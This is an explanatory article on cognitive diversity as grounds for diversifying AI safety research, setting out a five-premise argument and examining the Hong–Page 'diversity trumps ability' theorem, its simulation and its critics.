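# Cognitive diversity and group problem-solving as grounds for diversifying AI safety

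## Cognitive diversity and the argument for widening AI safety

Cognitive diversity is the degree to which members of a group differ in how they represent problems, what they know and which methods they try. Psychologists, economists and philosophers of science study it because people who think differently may, as a group, solve problems that equally able people who think alike could not. Some people in AI safety argue from this possibility that the field should recruit and fund a wider range of thinkers, since its problems are hard and its researchers resemble one another.

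AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment, which could cost people jobs and weaken their ability to make their own choices. Two other terms apply across these categories: misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and concentration of power, where AI helps a few people or organisations gain control over everyone else. Some researchers theorise about how advanced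 systems might behave, others test existing models for dangerous abilities or try to read their internal computations, and others draft rules for governments.

People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition that includes any research project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They find that in practice many researchers and organisations reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat algorithmic bias, privacy or the private concentration of power as marginal. Someone who counts the researchers working on bias and privacy will therefore see a more diverse field than someone who leaves them out, even if no one new has been recruited.

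### Kinds of difference

Suppose three people want to stop an AI system from deceiving its users. An auditor sees a problem of incentives and inspection, a neuroscientist sees one of reading internal states, and a lawyer sees one of liability. They also know different things and will try different things first. Researchers who model group problem-solving use "heuristic" to mean a rule for moving from the current solution to a possibly better one. Much of the theory concerns groups whose members have different heuristics.

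Demographic diversity means differences in social position, such as gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and class. Ten economists from ten countries who all took their doctorates in the same department have a good deal of it, but may have very little cognitive diversity. Three siblings who trained in law, biology and engineering have little demographic diversity, but may have a good deal of cognitive diversity. The US federal judiciary is a real example similar to the economists. *The New Diversity Crisis* (2017), a law review article, found federal judges quite diverse on demographic measures but extremely alike in less visible characteristics.

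Demographic and cognitive diversity do sometimes occur together. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, asked 33 people with a stake in the Western Baltic cod fishery to draw maps of what causes what in it. Groups with more varied identities also had more varied maps. But "identity" in that study meant a role, such as fisher, scientist, policymaker or tourism representative. A fisher and a marine biologist would be likely to draw different maps anyway, so the result is weak evidence about nationality or gender. *Social and cognitive diversity in science* (Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues, 2023) states that demographic diversity sometimes generates cognitive diversity, but not automatically. It also reports an argument that a demographically mixed group can do better even when its members think alike, because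 people who expect others to differ from them explain their views at more length and process information with more care.

Diversity of values is separate from cognitive diversity. Two machine learning engineers with the same training and tools may disagree completely about how much risk a society should accept for faster medical progress. Their values may lead them to choose different problems or notice different assumptions, but together they know no more technical methods than either knows alone.

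Cognitive diversity also differs from disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, observe that diversity of perspectives is neither necessary nor sufficient for disagreement. A chip engineer and a treaty lawyer may agree on everything they discuss and still be useful to each other because they have different skills, while two forecasters who took the same course and have the same data may disagree for years. Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, makes a related distinction between research groups whose members disagree and those whose members bring different skills. Members with different skills can carry out a project together that none could manage alone, whereas members who disagree can criticize each other's views but must eventually reach a common one if they want to publish as a group.

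There is a further ambiguity in what makes a group "diverse" at all, whichever attribute one has in mind. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, separate three ideas, and illustrate them with the crowd at a Sikh festival in Vancouver:

- On the egalitarian concept, a group is diverse when its members spread evenly over the categories. The crowd was not, since nearly everyone belonged to one religion.
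- On the representative concept, a group is diverse when it mirrors some reference population. The crowd was, if the reference population is North American Sikhs and the major sects turned up in proportion.
- On the "normic" concept, a group is diverse when its members depart from an assumed norm. The crowd was, because most Canadians with a religion are Christian and most of the crowd were not.

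Arguments about problem-solving mostly rely on the egalitarian concept of diversity, often with a weighting for how different the methods are. Public calls for diversity in AI safety often use a representative standard instead. Habli's *Why safe AI needs diversity*, for example, describes a British doctoral centre that hopes to build a research community as diverse as the society it serves. The essay moves between ethnicity and gender, the need for several disciplines on one supervisory team, and the public trust that a representative community might earn. These may all be good reasons for diversity, but they are different reasons. Collins and Evans complain that calls for demographic diversity in science often conflate two distinct claims, one of them about social justice. A case for fair access to research jobs does not depend on any finding about how groups solve problems.

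Confusing the concepts can also lead researchers to misread evidence. Steel and colleagues discuss a literature review which reported that increasing gender diversity was more likely to cause discord in mostly male settings than in balanced ones. The reviewers attributed this to the move away from homogeneity. If they were right, adding a few men to an overwhelmingly female group should cause the same discord. The data could not show this, because the large majority in the homogeneous groups also belonged to a socially dominant category.

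### Team, field and portfolio

Diversity can exist within a team, across a whole field, or across a funder's grants. A manager with twelve researchers, three from each of four disciplines, could form four teams of one discipline each or three teams that each include all four. The twelve are equally diverse either way, but the first arrangement puts most of the diversity between teams and the second puts most of it within them.

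Other fields have names for these levels. Ecologists distinguish diversity within a site, diversity between sites, and the total diversity of a region. In law, Abramson discusses Gerken's contrast between first-order diversity, where each jury reflects the makeup of its community, and second-order diversity, where juries differ from one another. The more closely each jury mirrors the community, the less juries can differ.

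Evidence about diversity at one level does not automatically carry over to another. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated a network of a hundred agents, each of which could see only four neighbours. In every round, an agent copied a neighbour with a better solution or, if there was none, tried a small change of its own. The researchers held total diversity constant and varied only how it was distributed. When agents differed in how they searched, mixing the types together worked best at every time scale. When they differed in the ideas they held, clustering like-minded agents worked better in the long run because it kept a variety of ideas alive across the network for longer. Even in a simple model, then, whether it helps to mix people within teams can depend on whether they differ in their methods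 or their ideas.

A funder's grants are only part of the field's work, so a foundation with a narrow portfolio may still widen the field by supporting a single neglected line of work. If it instead funds ten multidisciplinary teams that all pursue the same approach as everyone else, it adds nothing to the range of approaches, despite the variety within its teams.

### How diversity might help

"Diversity helps" is shorthand for several different claims. The philosopher of science Samuli Reijula's research group posted a table of eight functions that diversity can serve in science on its blog, reijulab (2026). In brief:

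- It gives everyone a voice, which is a matter of justice.
- Unbiased recruitment finds talent that a narrower search would waste.
- Some people explore uncertain options while others exploit the one that now looks best, and the community's collective memory is larger.
- When people pool their predictions, individual errors cancel.
- People with different assumptions attack one another's arguments and expose mistakes and biases.
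- A community goes on collecting evidence about rival theories instead of settling on one too early.
- In creative problem-solving, one person can make progress from the point where another is stuck.
- When circumstances change, a second-best option is already there.

The table is not exhaustive, and it omits costs. It also leaves out the division of specialised labour, in which each member does the part of a job they know. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) distinguish this from recombining different people's knowledge and from the social processes that diversity sets off in a team. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that diversity can help people judge how confident to be, even when it produces no new ideas. If a well-informed colleague reaches a different conclusion from the same facts, that is often a reason to be less confident. Agreement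 among people who reason in quite different ways is a reason to be more confident.

These mechanisms need different kinds of proof. Testing whether errors cancel means comparing pooled forecasts with outcomes and checking whether the forecasters tend to miss in the same direction. Testing whether one person's methods can make progress where another's get stuck requires tasks with scorable solutions and a record of how each person does alone. A community settles too early on a bad theory over a period of years, so short experiments with small teams won't detect it. The claim about justice needs a moral argument. The mechanisms also don't all favour the same working arrangements. Pooled forecasts are best when people err independently, which conversation can undermine, whereas criticism requires people to talk.

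### The argument in five premises

The full argument for widening AI safety on grounds of cognitive diversity follows. In it, "ability" means how well a person does when working alone.

1. AI safety researchers are alike in how they frame and attack problems.
2. The field's problems are of the kind where varied methods beat concentrated ability.
3. Real groups bear this out.
4. Recruitment and funding can raise the relevant kind of diversity.
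5. The gain exceeds what the same money would buy from the strongest people working on the best-looking approach.

Therefore AI safety should recruit and fund a wider range of thinkers.

"Diversity" must mean the same thing in every premise. Someone who supports premise 3 with studies of gender balance in company teams, and premise 4 with a plan to fund more research approaches, has changed both the kind of diversity and the level at which it applies. The argument also depends on all five premises, and if each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

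Premise 1 is a claim about minds and methods, so it needs evidence about how researchers think and work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who described a community with close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of intellectual monoculture. At a Stanford workshop, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Shazeda Ahmed stressed the community's close ties to three movements: effective altruism, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the rationalists, who want to improve human reasoning. Close ties and shared jargon are a reason to look for shared habits of thought. A direct test would give researchers the same problem and compare how they break it down and what they try. Ideally, it would also include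 researchers from another young field, since people in any discipline think alike to some degree. The test would also need a definition of "AI safety researcher".

Premise 2 needs a theory of when diverse groups do better, and an argument that AI safety's problems meet those conditions. The best-known candidate for the theory is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Under its assumptions, a random selection of diverse problem-solvers outperforms a team of the best individual ones. Rolin and colleagues note that diversity helps with sufficiently complex problems, while people can solve relatively simple ones without much of it. AI safety's problems include finding unexpected ways to misuse a model, proving a property of an algorithm and negotiating a treaty. These may not all benefit equally from diversity, so the argument may hold for only some of the field's work.

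The ideal evidence for premise 3 is an experiment that varies how people think, holds their individual ability roughly constant, and sets them a task that resembles research. Random assignment is important because good organisations may both perform well and attract a varied staff. Boudreau and Kaushik used part of this design when they randomly assigned 872 adults from fields such as law, engineering, design and the health sciences to 218 teams of four. Evidence about whole research fields, rather than teams, has to come from other sources, mostly the history of science and publication records.

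Premise 4 concerns what an institution can bring about. People from other backgrounds have to apply, get in, stay, and go on thinking differently, and any of these steps can fail. *More academic diversity in alignment*, a forum post, reports that two programmes, Refine and PIBBSS, had trouble recruiting the breadth of people they wanted. Those who do join face what Rolin and colleagues, citing earlier work, call a "novelty tax", the extra labour of developing and justifying an unfamiliar approach rather than working within an established one. A newcomer who has to master the field's standard texts before anyone will argue with them may also end up sounding like everyone else. An institution would therefore need to check what its recruits were working on some years later, and how, as well as who was hired.

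Premise 5 is about how to spend additional funding. Duijf describes a "diversity-expertise tradeoff", a possible tension between the individual expertise in a group and the group's diversity. *You don't need to be a genius to be in AI safety*, another forum post, instead blames the search for genius for a lack of diversity and a narrow focus. Testing the premise would require estimating what an unusual researcher adds to the existing group, subtracting the costs of communication and support, and comparing the result with what the strongest conventional candidate would have added for the same money. The premise also combines two trades, one between different and stronger people and one between neglected and favoured approaches. A funder could make one without the other, for instance by paying the most able conventional researchers it can find to work on something nobody else is trying.

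## The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, introduce the theorem behind premise 2 with a hiring decision. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem. All of them are capable, scoring between 60 and 90 per cent, and the organisation can hire either twenty of the highest scorers or twenty people at random. Researchers already accepted that when two groups have equally able members, the more diverse group does better. Hong and Page asked whether diversity could also make up for lower ability, and they presented their result as a set of conditions under which the random twenty are the better choice.

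The paper contains a computer simulation and a mathematical theorem. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) recalls that he wrote the simulation for fun as an assistant professor, found the result by accident, and then asked Hong to help find assumptions that would guarantee it. The theorem is simpler and makes the mechanism easier to see.

### Solvers and where they get stuck

In the model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, such as engine designs and their efficiency. Besides a heuristic, each solver has a perspective, which is a way of representing the solutions. Page illustrates perspectives with a cook whose soup tastes bland. The cook reaches for the cumin, notices the curry next to it and uses that instead. If the jars had been arranged by colour, the cook might have used cinnamon.

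For the theorem, Hong and Page compress perspective and heuristic into a single function, φ. If a solver starts from solution x, then φ(x) is the solution at which that solver stops. Writing V for the value of a solution, two rules apply to every solver:

- Solvers never make things worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x).
- Once a solver has stopped, trying again changes nothing: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).

The places where a solver stops are that solver's local optima, and better solutions may exist elsewhere. A solver's ability is the average value reached over all starting points, weighted by how likely each one is. All solvers judge solutions by the same V, so they agree on whether a change is an improvement. The theorem treats two people who think quite differently but always stop in the same places as the same solver.

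Members of a group can take turns, each searching from where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve the current solution. Hong and Page allow other procedures, and require only that a group stops at a solution x when every member is stuck there, so that φ(x) = x for all of them. Ten identical solvers therefore do exactly as well as one alone, because they all get stuck in the same places.

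Hong and Page acknowledge that their model leaves out communication and learning. People with different perspectives may have trouble understanding one another's solutions, so Hong and Page suggest that a firm might look for people with similar perspectives but different heuristics. Their result concerns only cognitive diversity, and they warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust, even where the two kinds of diversity occur together.

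### An example with four solutions

Romaniega's (2023) critique, *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The example has four solutions, and a search is equally likely to start at any of them. The table shows where each of three solvers stops.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
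|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Working alone, the solvers achieve these averages:

- Solver 1: (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4
- Solver 2: (1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1) / 4 = 11/16
- Solver 3: (1/2 + 1/2 + 3/4 + 1) / 4 = 11/16

Solver 1 is the best individual, and Solvers 2 and 3 are equally good. Now let them work in pairs.

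Together, Solvers 1 and 2 always reach the optimum, d, so the pair's average is 1. From a, Solver 1 moves to b and gets stuck, Solver 2 moves from b to c and gets stuck, and Solver 1 moves from c to d. A search that starts at b or c follows the rest of the same path.

Solvers 1 and 3 together average 3/4, the same as Solver 1 alone. Either can move from a to b, but neither can leave b. Solver 1 can move from c to d without help.

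Solvers 2 and 3 are the weaker individuals. From a, Solver 3 moves to b and Solver 2 moves on to c, where both are stuck. From b, Solver 2 moves to c. The pair therefore ends at c from three of the four starting points and at d from the other, for an average of (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1) / 4 = 13/16, which is better than Solver 1's 3/4. Romaniega states that a group without Solver 1 cannot outperform Solver 1, but the table shows that this pair does.

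Solvers 2 and 3 have the same ability, but Solver 2 raises Solver 1's average by a quarter and Solver 3 doesn't raise it at all, because Solver 1 gets stuck at b and only Solver 2 can move on from there. A second member's value depends on where the first gets stuck, so a test that scores each person alone can't measure it. Hong and Page similarly conclude that, in recruitment, how differently someone thinks from the rest of the group may matter more than that person's own score.

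### The assumptions

The theorem concerns a large supply of solvers of several kinds, for instance endless copies of Solvers 1, 2 and 3. Exactly one solution is the best. Call it "top", with a value of 1. Hong and Page then make three further assumptions:

- Difficulty: every solver sometimes fails. For each φ there is a starting point x such that φ(x) ≠ top.
- Diversity: from every solution except the best, somebody can make progress. For each x ≠ top there is a φ such that φ(x) ≠ x.
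- Uniqueness: one kind of solver has a higher average than all the others.

Romaniega's example satisfies all three conditions. No solver reaches d from every starting point. Solver 1 can move from a and c, and Solver 2 can move from b. Solver 1 has the highest average.

The theorem's diversity assumption is demanding. For every imperfect solution, at least one person in the pool of potential solvers must be able to find an improvement, however small. Thinking in unusual ways is not enough to guarantee this. The assumption that solvers never make a solution worse is also demanding, because it requires some competence from everyone. Page remarks that nobody should expect a group of anthropologists and economists put in a physics laboratory to produce cold fusion.

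The original paper also omitted the condition that no two solutions can have the same value. Romaniega credits Thompson with noticing that the theorem fails without it. A solver could then satisfy the diversity assumption by moving from one solution to another that is no better. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson rejects Hong and Page's arguments as fundamentally flawed.

### The theorem and its proof

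Suppose solvers are drawn at random from the supply, and every kind has some chance of turning up on each draw. The random group consists of N₁ draws. The best group consists of the N₁ solvers with the highest individual averages from a separate, larger set of N draws. Hong and Page proved that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N for which the random group outperforms the best group.

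The proof begins with the random group and shows that, as it grows, its members stop sharing places to get stuck. Let q be the chance of drawing the rarest kind of solver. By the diversity assumption, at least one kind can move from any given solution below the top, so a single draw is stuck there with probability at most 1 − q. The probability that n independent draws are all stuck there is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. If there are k solutions altogether, k − 1 of them lie below the top, so the chance that the whole group shares a sticking point at any of them is at most

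(k − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ.

This shrinks towards zero as n grows. In Romaniega's example, where each kind is equally likely, it equals 3 × (2/3)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for ten draws and less than 0.1 per cent for twenty. Hong and Page then apply the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result about long sequences of chance events, to conclude that the random group's average approaches 1 with probability one.

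The best group, by contrast, consists entirely of copies of the best solver once the draw contains at least N₁ of them, because one kind of solver is uniquely best and its copies take the top places in the ranking. By the law of large numbers, a very large draw will contain that many. If a third of the supply consists of Solver 1, for example, then about a third of a very large draw does too. Copies add nothing, so the group does only as well as one of its members. By the difficulty assumption, that member sometimes fails, so its average is below 1.

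The last step is to choose N₁ and N. N₁ must be large enough for the random group's average to exceed that of the single best solver. N must then be large enough for the larger draw to contain N₁ copies of that solver. Hong and Page allow a margin for chance by setting N to at least twice N₁ divided by the best solver's share of the supply.

With Romaniega's three solvers in equal shares and N₁ set at ten, the formula gives N = 2 × 10 ÷ 1/3 = 60. A draw of sixty contains twenty copies of Solver 1 on average, so the best ten will almost certainly all be Solver 1 and will score 3/4. The random ten beat that score if they include Solver 2 and at least one solver of another kind, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent. The theorem's conclusion holds with probability one, rather than 98 per cent, because the theorem doesn't fix the numbers in advance, so one can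 go on to larger groups after an unlucky run of draws.

Romaniega gives a shorter proof that the random group need not be close to perfect. The best solver gets stuck somewhere below the top. By the diversity assumption, another kind of solver can move on from that point. Together, these two therefore outperform the best solver alone, and any large enough random group will contain both. In the example, they are Solvers 1 and 2.

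The theorem does not guarantee that the required sizes are practical, such as twenty people out of 1,000. Page notes that if the best solver finds the optimum 99.9 per cent of the time, the random group will not win. The theorem technically covers that case too, since a single failure satisfies the difficulty assumption, but the random group might have to be very large before it failed less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

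### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation places 2,000 points in a ring and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has a heuristic of three different jumps, each between 1 and 12 points long. The order of the jumps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. The simulation puts solvers in groups of a fixed, modest size.

Hong and Page explain the search with a smaller ring of 200 points. A solver with jumps of 1, 4 and 11 starts at point 194 and first checks point 195. If 195 is lower than 194, the solver checks point 198. If 198 is higher than 194, the solver moves there and tries the jump of 11, which leads to point 9 because the numbering restarts after 200. The search continues until none of the three jumps leads to a higher point. A solver's score is the average height reached from every possible start.

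Group members take turns, each improving the solution as far as possible before passing it to the next, and the group stops when nobody can improve it further. Hong and Page also let members search simultaneously, and the findings did not seem to depend on which method they used.

In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 as individuals and scored 93.2 as a group. Ten random solvers averaged only 85.6 as individuals but scored 94.7 as a group. Working together added about nine points for the random solvers and about six for the best. However, even the worst solver was only three points behind the best, so picking solvers at random lowered the average individual score by only 1.5 points.

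Averages over fifty trials showed the same pattern:

| Group size | Longest jump | Ten or twenty best solvers | Random solvers | Random group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

Grim, Singer and colleagues reproduced the result in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They compared nine random solvers with the nine best on 1,000 different rings, with jumps of up to 12. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the best groups 92.53, and the random group scored higher in 97.6 per cent of the runs. The advantage on rings of this kind is therefore small but very reliable. Grim and colleagues got different results when they changed the landscape.

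The random group wins in the simulation even though the simulation doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee its win in the theorem. Every possible solver gets stuck at a point on the ring that is higher than each of the next twelve, because no jump is long enough to get past them. With random values, about one point in thirteen is like this, or roughly 150 of the 2,000. The diversity assumption is therefore false in the simulation, and even a group with every possible jump will often stop short of the highest point. The best group also consists of ten different heuristics rather than copies of one.

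### Why the best solvers resemble one another

Both results depend on the best solvers having too much in common. Hong and Page argue that this must happen as the pool grows, because many solvers in a large pool share the features that best suit the problem, and those solvers take the top places. In the theorem the best solvers are identical, which Hong and Page describe as an artefact of assuming a finite number of solutions. They report that in a more general version, under reasonable conditions, the best solvers are similar but not identical.

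The best heuristics on the ring clearly resemble one another. Grim and colleagues list the top nine for several landscapes. On one landscape, all nine include jumps of both 4 and 12, and many differ only in the order of their jumps or in a single jump. Together, the nine heuristics contain 27 jumps but only five different lengths: 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12. The whole group will therefore get stuck at any point from which none of those five lengths leads higher, even if a jump of 7 would. Random groups are missing far fewer lengths. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that the members of a random group of ten collectively had all twelve possible jumps in nearly half of cases.

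Hong and Page measured the diversity of two heuristics as the share of positions at which they differ. The ten best solvers averaged 71 per cent and the random ten 91 per cent. The measure understates how alike the best solvers are, because it depends on the order of the jumps as well as their lengths. For example, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although they contain the same three jumps and get stuck at the same points.

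Whether the best human experts resemble one another is an empirical question that neither the proof nor the simulation can settle. The best people in a profession may have had the same training, or they may have reached the top by different routes. In the model, the resemblance also depends on how small a share of the candidates is chosen. When Hong and Page raised the group size from ten to twenty while keeping the same 1,320 solvers, the best group included lower-ranked solvers and so was more varied, and the random group's lead fell by half. Page gives a more extreme case in which an employer has only fifteen candidates for ten places. The best ten are then almost certain to be diverse, and the employer should expect them to outperform a random ten.

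## What the theorem proves and what its critics reject

The theorem's best-known critic is the mathematician Abigail Thompson. In a 2014 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, she argued that the theorem was false as stated, trivial once corrected, and of no use to employers. Page and others replied, and Romaniega later extended the criticism. Several of the objections defeat the theorem but do not affect the simulation.

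### Tied values

Thompson's counterexample has four solutions, two of them equally good.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | c | b |
| b | 2 | b | c | b |
| c | 2 | c | c | b |
| d | 3 | d | d | d |

These solvers meet every condition that Hong and Page stated. Each sometimes fails, Solver 1 has the highest average (5/2, against 9/4 for the others), and at least one solver moves from every solution except the best. But only Solver 2 moves from b, and it goes to c, while only Solver 3 moves from c, and it goes back to b, so no solver can get from either to d. The three together can do no better than Solver 1 alone, so the random group cannot outperform the group of best solvers, whatever the group sizes.

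Thompson's repair is to require every solution to have a different value. Kuehn (2017), whom Romaniega quotes, preferred a tie-breaking rule, arguing that a shopper who is indifferent between an apple and an orange still buys one. Romaniega answers that such a rule only chooses between b and c, while the group needs someone who can reach d. That is right if the group tosses a coin between b and c. But if the rule ranks c above b and forbids solvers to move down the ranking, solver 3 can no longer go from c to b. Nobody can then leave c, so the example violates the diversity assumption and is no longer a counterexample.

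Page replied in 2015 that the counterexample violated a condition in Page's book *The Difference*, that some solvers can improve on any solution short of the best. Romaniega objects that the book's wording requires only that no such solution be a local optimum for everyone. If a local optimum is a solution that a solver cannot improve, the two wordings mean the same and Page is right about the book. However, the 2004 paper required only that some solver move to a different solution, not necessarily a better one, so its theorem was false. The corrected version is valid, as Thompson and Romaniega both accept.

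Romaniega found another error, in Hong and Page's claim that there must be a single best solver if all solutions have different values. In one counterexample, four solutions are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver can move only from the third to the fourth, and another can move only from either of the first two to the third. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach the best solution, so no random group can beat them. If the second solver's average were slightly higher, the theorem would apply again, because the "best group" would then consist entirely of copies of that solver and its score would fall from 1 to about 0.63. The outcome therefore depends on whether the two solvers tie exactly, and no test of job applicants is precise enough to establish that.

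### Is the theorem trivial?

Without the probability theory, the corrected theorem reduces to the claim that all the solvers together beat the best one alone if the best one sometimes fails and there is always a solver who can make progress. Thompson regards this as the theorem's entire content. Romaniega adds that the probability theory only gets the right solvers into the right groups, and would work just as well for coloured stones in a box.

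An obvious result can still correct a mistake. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, gives the example of a coach who picks the fastest runners for a relay team. Many people generalise from such cases and conclude that the best team consists of the best individuals. Hong and Page's work shows that this rule is not a conceptual truth, because it fails in a coherent model of group problem-solving. Mayo-Wilson expects many other models would show the same, and conjectures that in 2003 a random selection of professional basketball players would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, then the best player in the league. Mayo-Wilson also thinks people have oversold the result.

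A more damaging point from Romaniega is that the assumptions imply not only that a large enough random group beats the best solver, but that it finds the best solution every time and all its members agree on it. If real groups sometimes end in error or deadlock, at least one of the assumptions is false of them. The theorem could be defended on the grounds that every model idealises, but it gives no estimate for a group that only nearly meets its conditions. When physicists ignore friction, they can usually estimate how much difference it makes.

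Romaniega's further claim, that the random group succeeds because it contains the best solver, is less convincing. In his own four-solution example, the pair without the best solver has a higher average than the best solver and does worse only when starting from c. His claim that such a pair cannot outperform the best solver is true only if "outperform" means never doing worse from any starting point. The simulation doesn't fit his explanation either. Nine solvers drawn at random from 1,320 will include none of the nine best about 94 per cent of the time, yet random groups won 97.6 per cent of the runs by Grim and colleagues.

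### Clones and hiring

To show what the theorem compares, Thompson uses a die. Its six faces stand for six different solvers, and Solver 1 is the best.

1. Throw the die 50 times and put the resulting 50 solvers into Group A. It will almost certainly contain all six kinds, since the chance of missing any is at most 6 × (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 0.07 per cent.
2. Throw the die 10,000 times and put the best 50 of the results into Group B. Solver 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so Group B will be 50 copies of Solver 1.
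3. Compare them. Group A always finds the best solution, and Group B sometimes fails.

An employer with six applicants cannot hire fifty of them, or hire the best one fifty times. With 1,000 different applicants, each equally likely to be drawn, it would take about 7,500 random draws on average to include them all. By the formula in Romaniega's shorter proof, the best group would then come from a pool of about 15 million. The random group may not need everyone, since the best solver and one other who can get further are enough, but drawing two particular people out of 1,000 still takes 1,500 draws on average. Much smaller groups may also win on a given problem, but the theorem provides no way to tell when.

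The theorem therefore doesn't answer Hong and Page's opening question, whether to hire twenty high scorers or twenty people at random. In Romaniega's analysis, it in effect compares the single highest scorer with a group large enough to contain whoever is needed to beat that person. If the employer can hire each applicant only once, the high scorers can outperform the random group. In the four-solution example, the two highest scorers are Solver 1 and either of the others, who tie for second place. Together they average 0.875, while a random pair of different solvers averages about 0.854.

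Both critics also object to the assumption that copies add nothing. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people are unlikely to. Romaniega imagines using a magic wand to make a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred Taos would do no better than one. It would be more realistic to let one copy continue where another left off, or to let them divide the work, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that the random group will win.

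Hong and Page reply that the top solvers are identical only in the finite version. Romaniega examined the more general version in their 1998 paper and found that one of its assumptions places the best solvers close to the single best one. Hong and Page therefore assumed in both versions that the top solvers resemble each other. The simulation is a better answer to the clone objection, because no heuristic appears twice in its best group and the random group still outperforms it.

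### Two separate pieces of evidence

The simulation breaks the theorem's diversity assumption, as Thompson also objects, so the theorem does not guarantee the simulation's results. Grim and colleagues accept this, but treat the simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as a partial explanation. This is reasonable, because a result can hold even when the conditions that guarantee it are not met. The theorem applies to every problem that meets its conditions, but it does not specify a group size or margin of victory. The simulation gives both, but only for rings with random heights and solvers with three jumps.

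Page has conflated the theorem with the simulation. In a talk at the European Central Bank, which Romaniega quotes, Page compared the 20 best agents with 20 random ones and said that "if you do the math on this", the diverse group almost always wins with groups of 10 or 20. That frequency comes from the simulation, and nobody has proved it for problems in general.

Thompson also calls the simulated problem contrived, because a solver that checked all 2,000 points would always find the highest. This is true for a ring that small, but Hong and Page meant the ring as a simplified model of searches too large to check completely, such as a search through every possible engine design.

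### Randomness or coverage

Thompson argues that random choice, rather than diversity, explains the simulation's result. Computer scientists have long known that algorithms with random steps can outperform algorithms without them, for instance in testing whether a number is prime. As a check, Thompson built several groups of ten with the maximum possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure and compared them with 200 random groups. Every maximally diverse group did worse than the median random group. Thompson reasoned that if diversity had caused the gain, more of it should have helped.

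Grim and colleagues got the opposite result when they built the groups differently. They picked the first member at random, then crossed off each jump a member already had, so that later members repeated as few as possible. These groups beat random ones on every type of landscape tested. Singer, a co-author, defended the same conclusion in a companion paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

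Both results can be right, because the two sides measured diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure takes solvers two at a time and counts the positions at which their lists of jumps differ. Grim and colleagues looked at coverage, the share of all available heuristics that a group holds between its members. In this simulation, that means how many different jumps the members have among them. Thompson's article lists the members of one best group and one random group, with jumps of up to 20, so it is possible to compare the two measures on the same solvers:

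| | Ten best | Ten random | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in position, over all pairs | 120 | 131 | 135 |
| Different jumps in the group | 10 | 19 | 20 |

The best group is only 8 per cent less diverse than the random one by Hong and Page's measure, but it has about half the coverage. A group of ten can get a perfect score on their measure with only ten different jumps, if its members are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on round to (10, 1, 2). A random group of ten has about sixteen on average. A "maximally diverse" group in Thompson's test could therefore have had fewer different jumps than a typical random group, and so more places to get stuck.

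So coverage explains the simulation's results better than randomness does. Random selection is an easy way to get coverage when nobody knows which methods a group is missing, but someone who knows can do better by choosing members who have those methods.

Thompson's last objection is to the measure's name, since one could call the same numbers "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability. Coverage is less open to this objection because its mechanism is clear. If nobody in the group has a particular jump, the group gets stuck wherever only that jump leads higher. It is much harder to say what a missing jump corresponds to in a group of people. Mayo-Wilson points out that the simulation draws its solvers from every possible combination of jumps, while real people share schooling, professional training and social background. Their methods may fill only a small part of the possible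 range, in which case a randomly selected group of people would have poor coverage too.

### A theorem in favour of ability

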